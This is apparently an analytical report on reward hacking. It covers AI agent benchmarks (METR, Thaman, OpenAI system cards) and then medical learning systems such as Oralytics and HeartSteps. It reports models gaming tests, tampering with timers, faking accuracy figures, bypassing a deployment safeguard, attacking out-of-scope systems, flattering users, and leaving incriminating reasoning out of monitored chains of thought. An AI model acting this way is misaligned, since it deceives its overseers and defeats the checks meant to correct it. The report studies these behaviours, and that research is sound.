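*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on jobs such as searching through logs and building a small prediction program. Each job had an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. One job was to prepare data, train a predictor and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and inferred that it never loaded the predictor. The model then submitted an empty file in place of the predictor, along with invented accuracy figures.

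Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but was then trained mainly on examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

These percentages seem to be shares of 180 tasks. Thaman gave each model 40 single tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks, which would add 140 more. The total must be larger than 40, because one case in 40 would be 2.5%, not 0.6%. If it is 180, DeepSeek-V3 exploited one task and R1-Zero exploited 25. Finding no cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and the real uncertainty is greater because tasks in the same chain are not independent.

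Thaman counts a run as containing an exploit if a program finds certain events in its log, such as reading a hidden file that contains the answers, even if the model's final answer is correct. Thaman also checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But with a sample this small, up to 7% of all unflagged runs could still contain one. Because most runs were unflagged, the program could have missed about as many exploits as it caught.

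Simple repairs, such as removing access to a hidden file, lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing task success. Harder versions of the tasks raised the rate for models that had seemed almost free of exploits. The exploit rate therefore depends on the environment as well as the model.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes the same point with 21 text games with planted exploits. A model's hacking rate in one kind of game did not predict its rate in another, and rates varied widely even between games with the same type of loophole. A single "gaming rate" for a model would therefore be an average over whichever loopholes the researchers chose.

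### What METR found in ordinary capability tests

METR, a research nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, came across gaming while trying to measure something else. Its two main sets of tasks are HCAST, which covers many kinds of software work, and RE-Bench, which covers the engineering side of AI research and often requires the model to make a program run faster or score higher.

METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all attempts by OpenAI's o3, according to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in 2025. The frequency varied between tasks. In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time.

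METR's counts for two later OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cover HCAST and RE-Bench together. *EvilGenie* (2025), a study of reward hacking in programming, reports METR's count for GPT-5, and METR itself reports the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Model | Tasks | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | All attempts | – | About 1% |
| o3 | One RE-Bench task | 5 of 24 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | HCAST and RE-Bench | 18 of 789 | 2.3% |
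| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | HCAST and RE-Bench | 14 of 385 | 3.6% |

The gap between 1% and 21% for o3 is too large to be chance, although the 21% comes from only 24 runs, so the true rate on that task could be anywhere from about 7% to 42%. An overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If a model games 0.5% of 1,000 ordinary software tasks and 20% of 100 research-engineering tasks, its overall rate is 2.3%. Doubling the number of research-engineering tasks raises that rate to 3.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

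The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily be chance. Even if it is real, it might reflect a different mix of tasks.

Hacking rates on individual tasks can be far higher than these averages. In one RE-Bench task, an AI system has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting model nearly the same. METR reported very high hacking rates on this task, according to a small replication project published by BlueDot.

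Counting how often a model cheats takes considerable judgement, as METR's procedure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of the 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. They counted a run only if the cheating was unambiguous and made the attempt look successful, so they treated failed attempts to cheat as ordinary failures. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models. If it worked equally well here, it missed only about one case, but that test is weak evidence of how well it detects new kinds of exploits.

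### When cheating decides the score

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the 14 hacked runs as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, but METR's overall assessment of the model stayed the same.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating changed the result completely. METR (2026) published three estimates in June.

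| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, compared with 1.4 times for the earlier model. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

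METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The definition covers both gaming and tampering, so METR's figures can't be used as a separate rate for either one.

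METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it gave no percentage. Readers can't calculate one from the three estimates either, because a few hacks on very long tasks can change a time horizon more than many hacks on short ones. METR also thinks the prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats. It did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

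### What developers report about their newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests and from outside organisations. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model, though Anthropic has since released newer ones. In the table below, the comparison model is Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's tests and GPT-5.6 Sol for the others.

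| Test | Newer model | Comparison model | Denominator | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking on impossible coding problems | Mythos Preview: 37.5% | 45.0% | – | Anthropic |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Mythos Preview: 20.0% | 37.5% | – | Anthropic |
| Hacking on impossible computer-use tasks | Mythos Preview: 13.3% | 24.0% | – | Anthropic |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | Mythos Preview: 3.8% | 31.6% | – | Anthropic |
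| Attacking a planted shortcut in a hacking test | Astra: 0% | 55.4% | – | OpenAI |
| Trying to get round a warning | Astra: 19% | 64% | – | OpenAI |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | Astra: 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) | 54,218 tasks each | OpenAI |
| Falsifying data labels in simulated research | Astra: 17 (0.17%) | 36 (36%) | 10,000 and 100 runs | Apollo Research |
| Out-of-scope attacks in a simulated hacking test | Astra: 60 (12%) | – | 499 runs | UK AI Security Institute |

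Anthropic's tests come closest to measuring reward gaming, because a model that appears to solve an impossible problem must have exploited something. The rates are high partly because the only honest option is to admit failure. All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with as few as 40 runs per condition. With 40 runs, the difference between 37.5% and 45.0% would be three runs.

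Several of the other tests measure whether a model stays within set limits. A model that retries a blocked action breaks a rule but may not improve its score.

OpenAI's planted-shortcut test does involve a score. The model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret code, and OpenAI hid a second code in a nearby part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI used only the hardest problems to make this shortcut as tempting as possible. Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives Sol's rate as 48% on what appears to be the same test, perhaps at other settings. Astra never attacked the shortcut, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

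However, Astra's clean record on OpenAI's test did not carry over to another simulated hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that it might be in a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

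### The nearest thing to a rate in real use

No AI developer appears to have published how often its models game their rewards when ordinary people use them. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's simulation of coding work, which started from real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent.

OpenAI removed the final turn from the conversation in each of 54,218 past tasks and had Sol and Astra each write a new one. Another language model imitated the tools the agent would have used. A monitor gave each result a severity from 0 to 4. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked a model to pick the original from pairs of original and simulated versions. It wrongly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

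Severity 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. Results like this occurred in about one task in 1,600.

At severity 1 or 2, which includes overstating confidence or success, the monitor flagged Astra on 13.62% of tasks and Sol on 19.46%. The misbehaviour rate therefore changes by a factor of more than 200 depending on how serious a case must be to count. Reward hacking is only one of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tracks, so these figures are upper limits on what the monitor would call reward hacking.

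The simulation is limited even as a measure of Codex use, because it covers a single final turn rather than a whole job, and OpenAI's staff are not typical customers. OpenAI describes the results as a better guide to risk inside the company than to safety outside it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, and withdrew it within days. The new version was conspicuously sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong or upset.

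In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their ratings can favour agreement.

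The thumbs-up was supposed to indicate a helpful answer, but it went wrong as a proxy in a product that millions of people used. Most users presumably rated the answers honestly, so the measurement was intact and the flattery was gaming in the sense used by Everitt and colleagues. It would be closer to feedback tampering if the flattery had also changed what users wanted from an answer. OpenAI has not shown how much of the problem came from the ratings. It made several changes at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

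OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like the answers will probably miss sycophancy, because users tend to like sycophantic answers. There is still no count of how many answers were sycophantic.

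### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to measure the agents' hacking skills in isolation. It has since begun developing tests, based partly on the incident, of how agents with separate tasks find one another, exchange information and coordinate. On OpenAI's planted-shortcut test, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4% of Astra's.

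OpenAI says misbehaviour in coding work usually happens because agents are too eager to finish the task and treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It cites the incident as a more severe case. This doesn't show that the agents were gaming their scores, but the attack was much more serious than an exploit inside a test because it reached another company's systems.

The incident also shows why *EvalSafetyGap* asks for the number of independent runs. Agents that share messages can influence one another, so if several join the same attack, it may be more accurate to count them as one case. Calculating the rate of such incidents would require a count of comparable tests in which none occurred, and nobody has published that count.

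OpenAI says that very difficult problems were central to the incident, and it built its planted-shortcut test in response. Sol's high rate on that test and Thaman's results on harder tasks both suggest that models use exploits more often when honest attempts keep failing.

### Rare, or undercounted?

Blatant gaming is probably rare in everyday use. METR's published rates for whole test sets range from 1% to 4%, on demanding tasks with automatic scoring. *EvilGenie* found a rate of 0.7% for GPT-5 on programming tasks with clear instructions. Most everyday requests are easier and have no scoring program to game. In OpenAI's simulation for Astra, serious misbehaviour of all kinds occurred in less than 0.1% of tasks. Thaman found that basic repairs could remove most exploits.

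Even a low rate of gaming can produce many cases over enough tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of gaming each task, independently of the others, it has a 63% chance of gaming at least one in 100. At Astra's rate in the simulation, a million coding tasks would include about 630 with serious misbehaviour.

One reason researchers may undercount gaming is that their monitors miss some cases. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of gaming cases when it acted as a judge, and METR found the same miss rate in its study of GPT-5. The cases GPT-5 missed in *EvilGenie* were all ambiguous, so it was probably better at catching obvious exploits than these figures suggest. But an undercount would be hardest to notice in ambiguous cases.

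Many monitors also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. Thaman found an explicit justification for the exploit there in 72% of cases and none in the rest. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in its simulation from the chain of thought, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra's serious flags fell by 53%, too large a drop to be chance, but some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less rather than behaving better. OpenAI's other tests, several of which look at what the model did, make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement.

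Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore a less likely explanation for the difference, although the check misses cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra expressed test awareness in about half of the samples at maximum effort, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

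METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since they might have learned to hide them. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a fall in the rate of detected cheating hard to interpret. Developers would need evidence from outside the chain of thought to show that the models had improved.

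Some kinds of gaming can't be counted as separate cases. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of answers to clinicians, a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the marking criteria, even if the extra length doesn't help, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. This lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. Some of the extra text was probably useful, and no single answer is clearly an exploit, so a count of cheating runs would not include these answers, even though several points of the score may depend on length.

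On balance, the evidence suggests that AI systems rarely use obvious exploits on ordinary tasks. The rate of milder behaviour, such as flattery, padding and exaggerated claims of success, is much less certain and may be high. Users are also least likely to report this milder behaviour, because the answer looks good to them.

A hospital could learn little from either rate about how often a heparin pump would game its reward. The figures for language models are averages over many different tasks, most of which may offer nothing to exploit. A pump repeats one task, so if it has learned to exploit a loophole in its reward, it can do so again with every blood test.

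## What is known about medical systems already in use?

Most medical AI in use today could not learn the heparin pump's behaviour on a ward, because its developers stop training it before it reaches patients. It can still repeat bad behaviour learned in training, but to discover a new loophole in use, it would have to choose actions, receive a score that depends on them and change its behaviour in response. The clearest medical examples of systems that do all three are those that decide when to send messages to people's phones.

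| Kind of system | What it optimises | Does it learn in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifiers, such as sepsis alerts and image readers | Agreement with labelled past cases | No |
| Automated insulin pumps | Glucose near a target, under set control rules | Some adjust their settings by a fixed formula |
| Phone-based health programmes | Brushing, steps or app use soon after a message | Yes, nightly to weekly |
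| Care-management systems trained on records | Predicted cost, or fewer hospital visits | No |
| Language-model assistants | Ratings of answers, before release | Not usually |
| Utah's prescription refill pilot | Unclear | Unclear |

A sepsis alert produces a risk score, and nothing that happens afterwards changes how it calculates the next one. It can be wrong or out of date, but it has no reward to increase. Such systems are common. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026), an editorial in a nursing management journal, cites a survey in which US hospitals' use of predictive AI rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Its use for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

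Automated insulin pumps are more like the imagined heparin pump, because they change a drug dose without a person's approval. However, commercial pumps follow control rules that engineers fixed before sale. Some update their estimate of the wearer's daily insulin needs, but they don't test different strategies to find the one that scores best. A pump can still act on a bad reading. If the wearer sleeps on the glucose sensor, the pressure can make the reading falsely low, and the pump may deliver less insulin. This is a measurement error rather than reward gaming, because the false reading doesn't improve any score for the pump.

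### Phone programmes that learn from their users

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the learning algorithm in the app's second version, designed for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. It updates its policy every night.

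Like the heparin tests, this reward leaves time unmeasured, because its five half-hour windows cover only two and a half hours of the day. If a suggestion persuades someone to take their evening walk at six instead of seven, the reward may rise even though they walk no further that day. The algorithm uses the previous day's step count as context but isn't rewarded for raising it. Liao and colleagues don't report that the algorithm exploited this, which could be checked simply by comparing daily totals with the half-hour counts. They warn that hand movements add noise to the wristband's step count.

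Their main worry was that people would tire of the messages. In the first version of HeartSteps, suggestions had less effect when people had recently received many of them. The second version therefore keeps a running "dosage":

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a suggestion

Each suggestion's contribution to the dosage halves in a little under three days. The algorithm compares the expected benefit of another suggestion with the estimated harm to later rewards at the current dosage, so it can withhold a suggestion when the harm outweighs the benefit. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) reports that researchers refined the algorithm or the protocol with each successive HeartSteps trial.

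MiWaves, an app intended to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, uses a weaker proxy. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its reward was engagement with the app and its messages. The algorithm had access to each person's recently reported cannabis use but received no reward for lowering it. The reward would therefore be higher for someone who enjoyed the app and kept smoking than for someone who gave up cannabis and stopped opening the app.

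The MiWaves trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each for 30 days. The algorithm updated daily, so this was online learning on people in a health trial. Its reward was engagement, which could rise without a fall in cannabis use. Trella and colleagues report crashes and a mix-up in which one participant received the decision meant for another. They do not report gaming, but their paper is about keeping the software running and does not compare engagement with cannabis use.

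### Oralytics, a toothbrushing programme

Oralytics has the best-documented reward of these systems. Participants use an electric toothbrush with sensors, and an algorithm decides before each usual morning and evening brushing time whether to send a message to their phone. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the reward before the main trial began. They first defined brushing quality:

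quality = the smaller of (seconds spent brushing − seconds pressing too hard) and 180

Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. The designers capped the score at 180 so that the algorithm would not encourage people to brush for far too long. The cap is a precaution against reward gaming, but the score still rises between the 120 seconds that dentists recommend and 180 seconds.

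The algorithm's reward is this quality score minus a penalty for sending the message. Oralytics needs the penalty because it uses a *contextual bandit*, a simple learning algorithm that chooses actions based only on their immediate reward. The designers assumed that a message could never make the next brushing session worse, so without the penalty the algorithm would have no incentive to stop sending messages, even as people grew tired of them.

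The cost depends on two running averages over roughly the past week, one of the person's brushing and one of how often they received messages. One part, ξ₁, applies when a person already brushes well, averaging more than 111 seconds, and has received messages at more than half of the opportunities. The other part, ξ₂, applies when a person has received messages at more than 80% of the opportunities, regardless of how they brush.

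| Average brushing quality | Recent opportunities with a message | Cost of another message |
|---|---|---|
| 115 seconds | 40% | 0 |
| 115 seconds | 60% | ξ₁ |
| 115 seconds | 90% | ξ₁ + ξ₂ |
| 60 seconds | 60% | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 90% | ξ₂ |

Suppose a message would add 10 seconds of brushing and ξ₁ is 20. For the good brusher at 60%, sending it changes the reward by 10 − 20 = −10, so the algorithm gets a higher reward by not sending it. For the poor brusher at 60%, sending it adds the full 10. The designers tuned the two penalties in a simulator and judged the results by brushing quality alone, because the penalties were only a means of improving it. The thresholds, however, are the designers' estimate of when people get annoyed. If people tire of messages sooner, the algorithm will send too many, and its reward will not reflect the mistake straight away.

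The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, who each took part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the algorithm updated every Sunday, using data from everyone in the trial. An engineering fault spoiled the records of seven people, leaving 72 for analysis.

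To find out whether the algorithm had learned anything, the researchers reran it 500 times in simulations in which messages made no difference in a given situation. If its estimates from the real run looked like the simulated ones, its apparent learning could easily be chance. It had probably learned that an evening message helped people who had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It had also probably learned that a morning message did not help people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had opened the app and had received messages fairly often. A third apparent finding, about morning messages to poor brushers, looked like chance.

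Everyone in this trial received messages from the algorithm, so there was no control group, and the analysis did not measure dental disease. The analysis shows that the algorithm learned something about its reward, but it does not show that the messages improved anyone's dental health.

### Would the monitoring have caught gaming?

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) divides faults into three levels. Red faults, such as sending far too many messages, harm participants or the study's data. Yellow faults interfere with learning, and green faults only need to be recorded for later analysis. Staff checked the number of messages each participant received every day. The paper cites the article by Challen and colleagues for its advice on unfamiliar data and levels of confidence, not for its heparin warning.

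The system's learning service went down twice, affecting 23 participants the first time and 24 the second, and their phones used a message schedule that the system had stored earlier. Staff also noticed that few participants had any messages scheduled and traced this to software that had sent out blank schedules. The checks for an unreasonable number of messages never found a problem in either Oralytics or MiWaves, according to the 2026 monitoring paper.

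This kind of monitoring can miss faults. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) analyses toothbrushing data that probably come from the same trial. It excludes ten participants because synchronisation problems caused them to receive messages outside their 70-day period.

Reward gaming would be even harder to notice. The checks described look for crashes, missing data, invalid probabilities and unusual numbers of messages. An algorithm could send a normal number of messages, receive valid data and still raise its reward without improving anyone's brushing. For example, a participant might respond to a message by leaving the toothbrush running in the air, which would count as brushing and never as pressing too hard. If that happened often, the algorithm would learn to send more of those messages.

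None of these papers reports anything like this, and Oralytics had few ways to cause it. The algorithm controlled only whether to send a message, and separate software chose the content at random. The designers also kept the probability of sending away from 0 and 1 so that they could analyse the results, and this limit prevented the algorithm from committing fully to any strategy.

A second trial should provide better evidence of benefit. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of its registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230 people between January 2026 and September 2027, with coaching for only one of the randomised groups. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, another copy, describes an algorithm that will adjust the content, timing and frequency of messages.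 Control over content gives the algorithm more ways to help users, but also more ways to game its reward. The main outcome is brushing as the toothbrush records it. Unlike the result of a dental examination, this measure would improve if a brush were left running, and so would the algorithm's data.

### When cost stands in for need

The best-known harm from a proxy in deployed medical AI came from an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm, which did not learn while in use, was examined by Obermeyer and colleagues in a 2019 paper in *Science*. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm predicted each patient's cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

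However, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score for automatic enrolment in the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

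The problem arose because people had chosen the wrong target, not because an agent was searching for loopholes. The algorithm predicted cost quite accurately. It did not choose treatments and received no reward when its score missed a sick patient. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the disparity fell by 84%. They found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health.

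Cost remains a common target. Park and Newbold describe a staffing system in a large emergency department. Its main reported result was a lower hourly cost for nurses, without measurable harm to patient flow. People still approve the system's recommendations. If it acted alone, harm that the recorded indicators miss would not count against it.

Newer care-management systems use reinforcement learning to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on the records of 3,175 patients in Virginia and Washington who had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The system chose among nine options, such as help with housing, food or substance use. Its reward fell after an emergency visit or hospital admission, and rose when a patient's calculated risk went down or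 the chosen help matched the patient's main type of risk.

The researchers estimate that following the system's advice would have reduced the share of patients with an emergency visit or admission from 58% to 46%, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 22 percentage points. The estimate comes from a model, because nobody had yet followed the advice. All six authors work for the company Waymark.

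Some of the system's advice was also far from normal practice. Staff had chosen substance use support less than 0.1% of the time, but the system recommended it 26% of the time. Mental health support fell from 34% of staff choices to 4% of the system's. Basu and colleagues say that the system often identified substance use behind symptoms such as anxiety. That may be right, but the records contain almost no examples of what happens after staff offer substance use support. The system could have overestimated the value of an unfamiliar option, as offline learners tend to do, or favoured it because of the bonus for matching a risk category. A randomised trial could test whether patients benefit.

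Basu and colleagues recommend monitoring for reward hacking once such a system is in use. Part of their concern, which is sensible, is that care workers might learn which inputs produce the recommendation they want, though that would be gaming by the staff rather than by the system.

### Chatbots and prescription refills

Developers train language-model assistants on ratings and other rewards before release, and a conversation with a patient does not normally change the model. Companies may use conversations to train later versions, so a flawed reward can still cause harm over several updates. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the field, found no study in which a language model reasoned and chose among a fixed set of actions in a live system that kept learning from new data. The closest examples were open-ended chatbots, including a therapy chatbot and a health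 coach.

More autonomous products are arriving. Goodman and Morgan (2026) report in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026 in which AI renews prescriptions autonomously, the first of its kind in the United States. That month, OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to a user's medical records and wearable data.

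Goodman and Morgan worry about how systems like the refill software hand over difficult cases. Human experts monitor such a system, but a doctor takes over only after the system identifies a case as difficult. Goodman and Morgan argue that AI is much worse at indicating when it is uncertain than at passing medical exams, and that companies may lack incentives to make it more cautious.

If developers trained the refill software by rewarding it for completing renewals without help, it could score higher by referring fewer patients to doctors, much like the agent that avoids blood tests because they might bring bad news. There is no public evidence that the refill system does this. But a doctor who reviews only the referred cases would not see those the software should have referred but didn't.

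### What regulators can see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some medical devices to change after it has authorised them. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes in advance the planned changes, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as updates that people review.

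A plan like this could in principle permit a device that keeps learning, but only within limits the manufacturer had specified. A heparin pump that could develop any new dosing pattern would be hard to fit into such a plan. In 2019, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically had "locked" algorithms, which give the same output for the same input. Its public list of AI devices does not identify which ones learn in use, so it cannot show whether any authorised device now learns continuously.

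The FDA does not review all software used in health care. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on tools that support clinical decisions, and Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without FDA review. Park and Newbold point out that much of the scheduling and documentation software changing nurses' work is not regulated as a medical device.

For devices it does regulate, the FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These reports could reveal a pump that gave a sudden overdose or a controller that stopped working, but they are much less likely to reveal a pump that timed its doses to make test results look good. If a patient developed a clot, staff would see good readings on the chart and might reasonably blame the illness. Someone would need the dose log, the test times and the reward function to recognise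 gaming. The FDA also warns that these reports can't establish how often a problem occurs, because many events go unreported and the number of devices in use is often unknown.

### What does the absence of reports show?

In their November 2026 editorial, Park and Newbold discuss the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. They write that "nothing comparable has been reported from clinical practice", which is probably true. Most clinical AI cannot choose a series of actions, and Park and Newbold write that clinical systems remain far more constrained.

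But the statement is weak evidence that reward gaming is absent from medicine. Park and Newbold cite no search for cases and don't say how many systems anyone has checked. Their editorial is an argument about future risks, and the incident is only an illustration. Less obvious gaming, such as messages that raise app use without reducing cannabis use, also would not be comparable to a break-in.

Gaming could harm many patients without anyone reporting it. As a hypothetical example, suppose it harms 100 patients. In each case, there is a 10% chance that someone suspects the device, then a 10% chance that an investigation identifies gaming, then a 50% chance that anyone reports it. Each case therefore has a 0.5% chance of producing a report, and the chance of no reports at all is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%.

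A count of properly checked cases would make the absence informative. If each case has a probability p of gaming, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on p, which for large n is roughly

p = 3/n

If no gaming is found in 300 checked cases, the rate is unlikely to exceed about 1%. With 3,000 cases, that limit falls to 0.1%. If nobody knows how many cases were checked, we can't calculate an upper limit from the absence of reports.

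The checks also have to be able to detect gaming. If they would catch only half of the cases, the limit from 300 clean results doubles to about 2%. The cases also have to be independent. Oralytics made two decisions a day for 79 people over 70 days, or about 11,000 in total, but they all came from one shared policy. If researchers examined every decision and found no gaming, they would have strong evidence about that policy but very little about how often such algorithms learn to game their rewards, because the trial is close to a single case of an algorithm learning.

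Park and Newbold suggest that hospitals keep a register of every system that takes over nursing tasks, including what it optimises and who approved that objective. The register would help supply the missing count if someone also compared each system's score with what happened to its patients.
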